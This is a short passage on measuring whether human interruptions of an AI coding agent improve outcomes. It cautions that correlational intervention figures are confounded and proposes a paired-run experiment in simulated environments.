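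These figures don't measure whether interrupting helped. People tend to interrupt when the work is already going badly, so interrupted turns could end worse than others even if every interruption improved the result. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A better agent would succeed more often and need less help, so these changes also don't mean that the interventions did harm.

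A fairer test would use the paired runs of *SWE-Shift* with real interruptions. One run would receive the user's message, and the user would repair the other run's finished work by hand. Comparing the results and the user's total time would show whether interrupting was worthwhile. Both runs would need a simulated environment, because otherwise each could send the same email.
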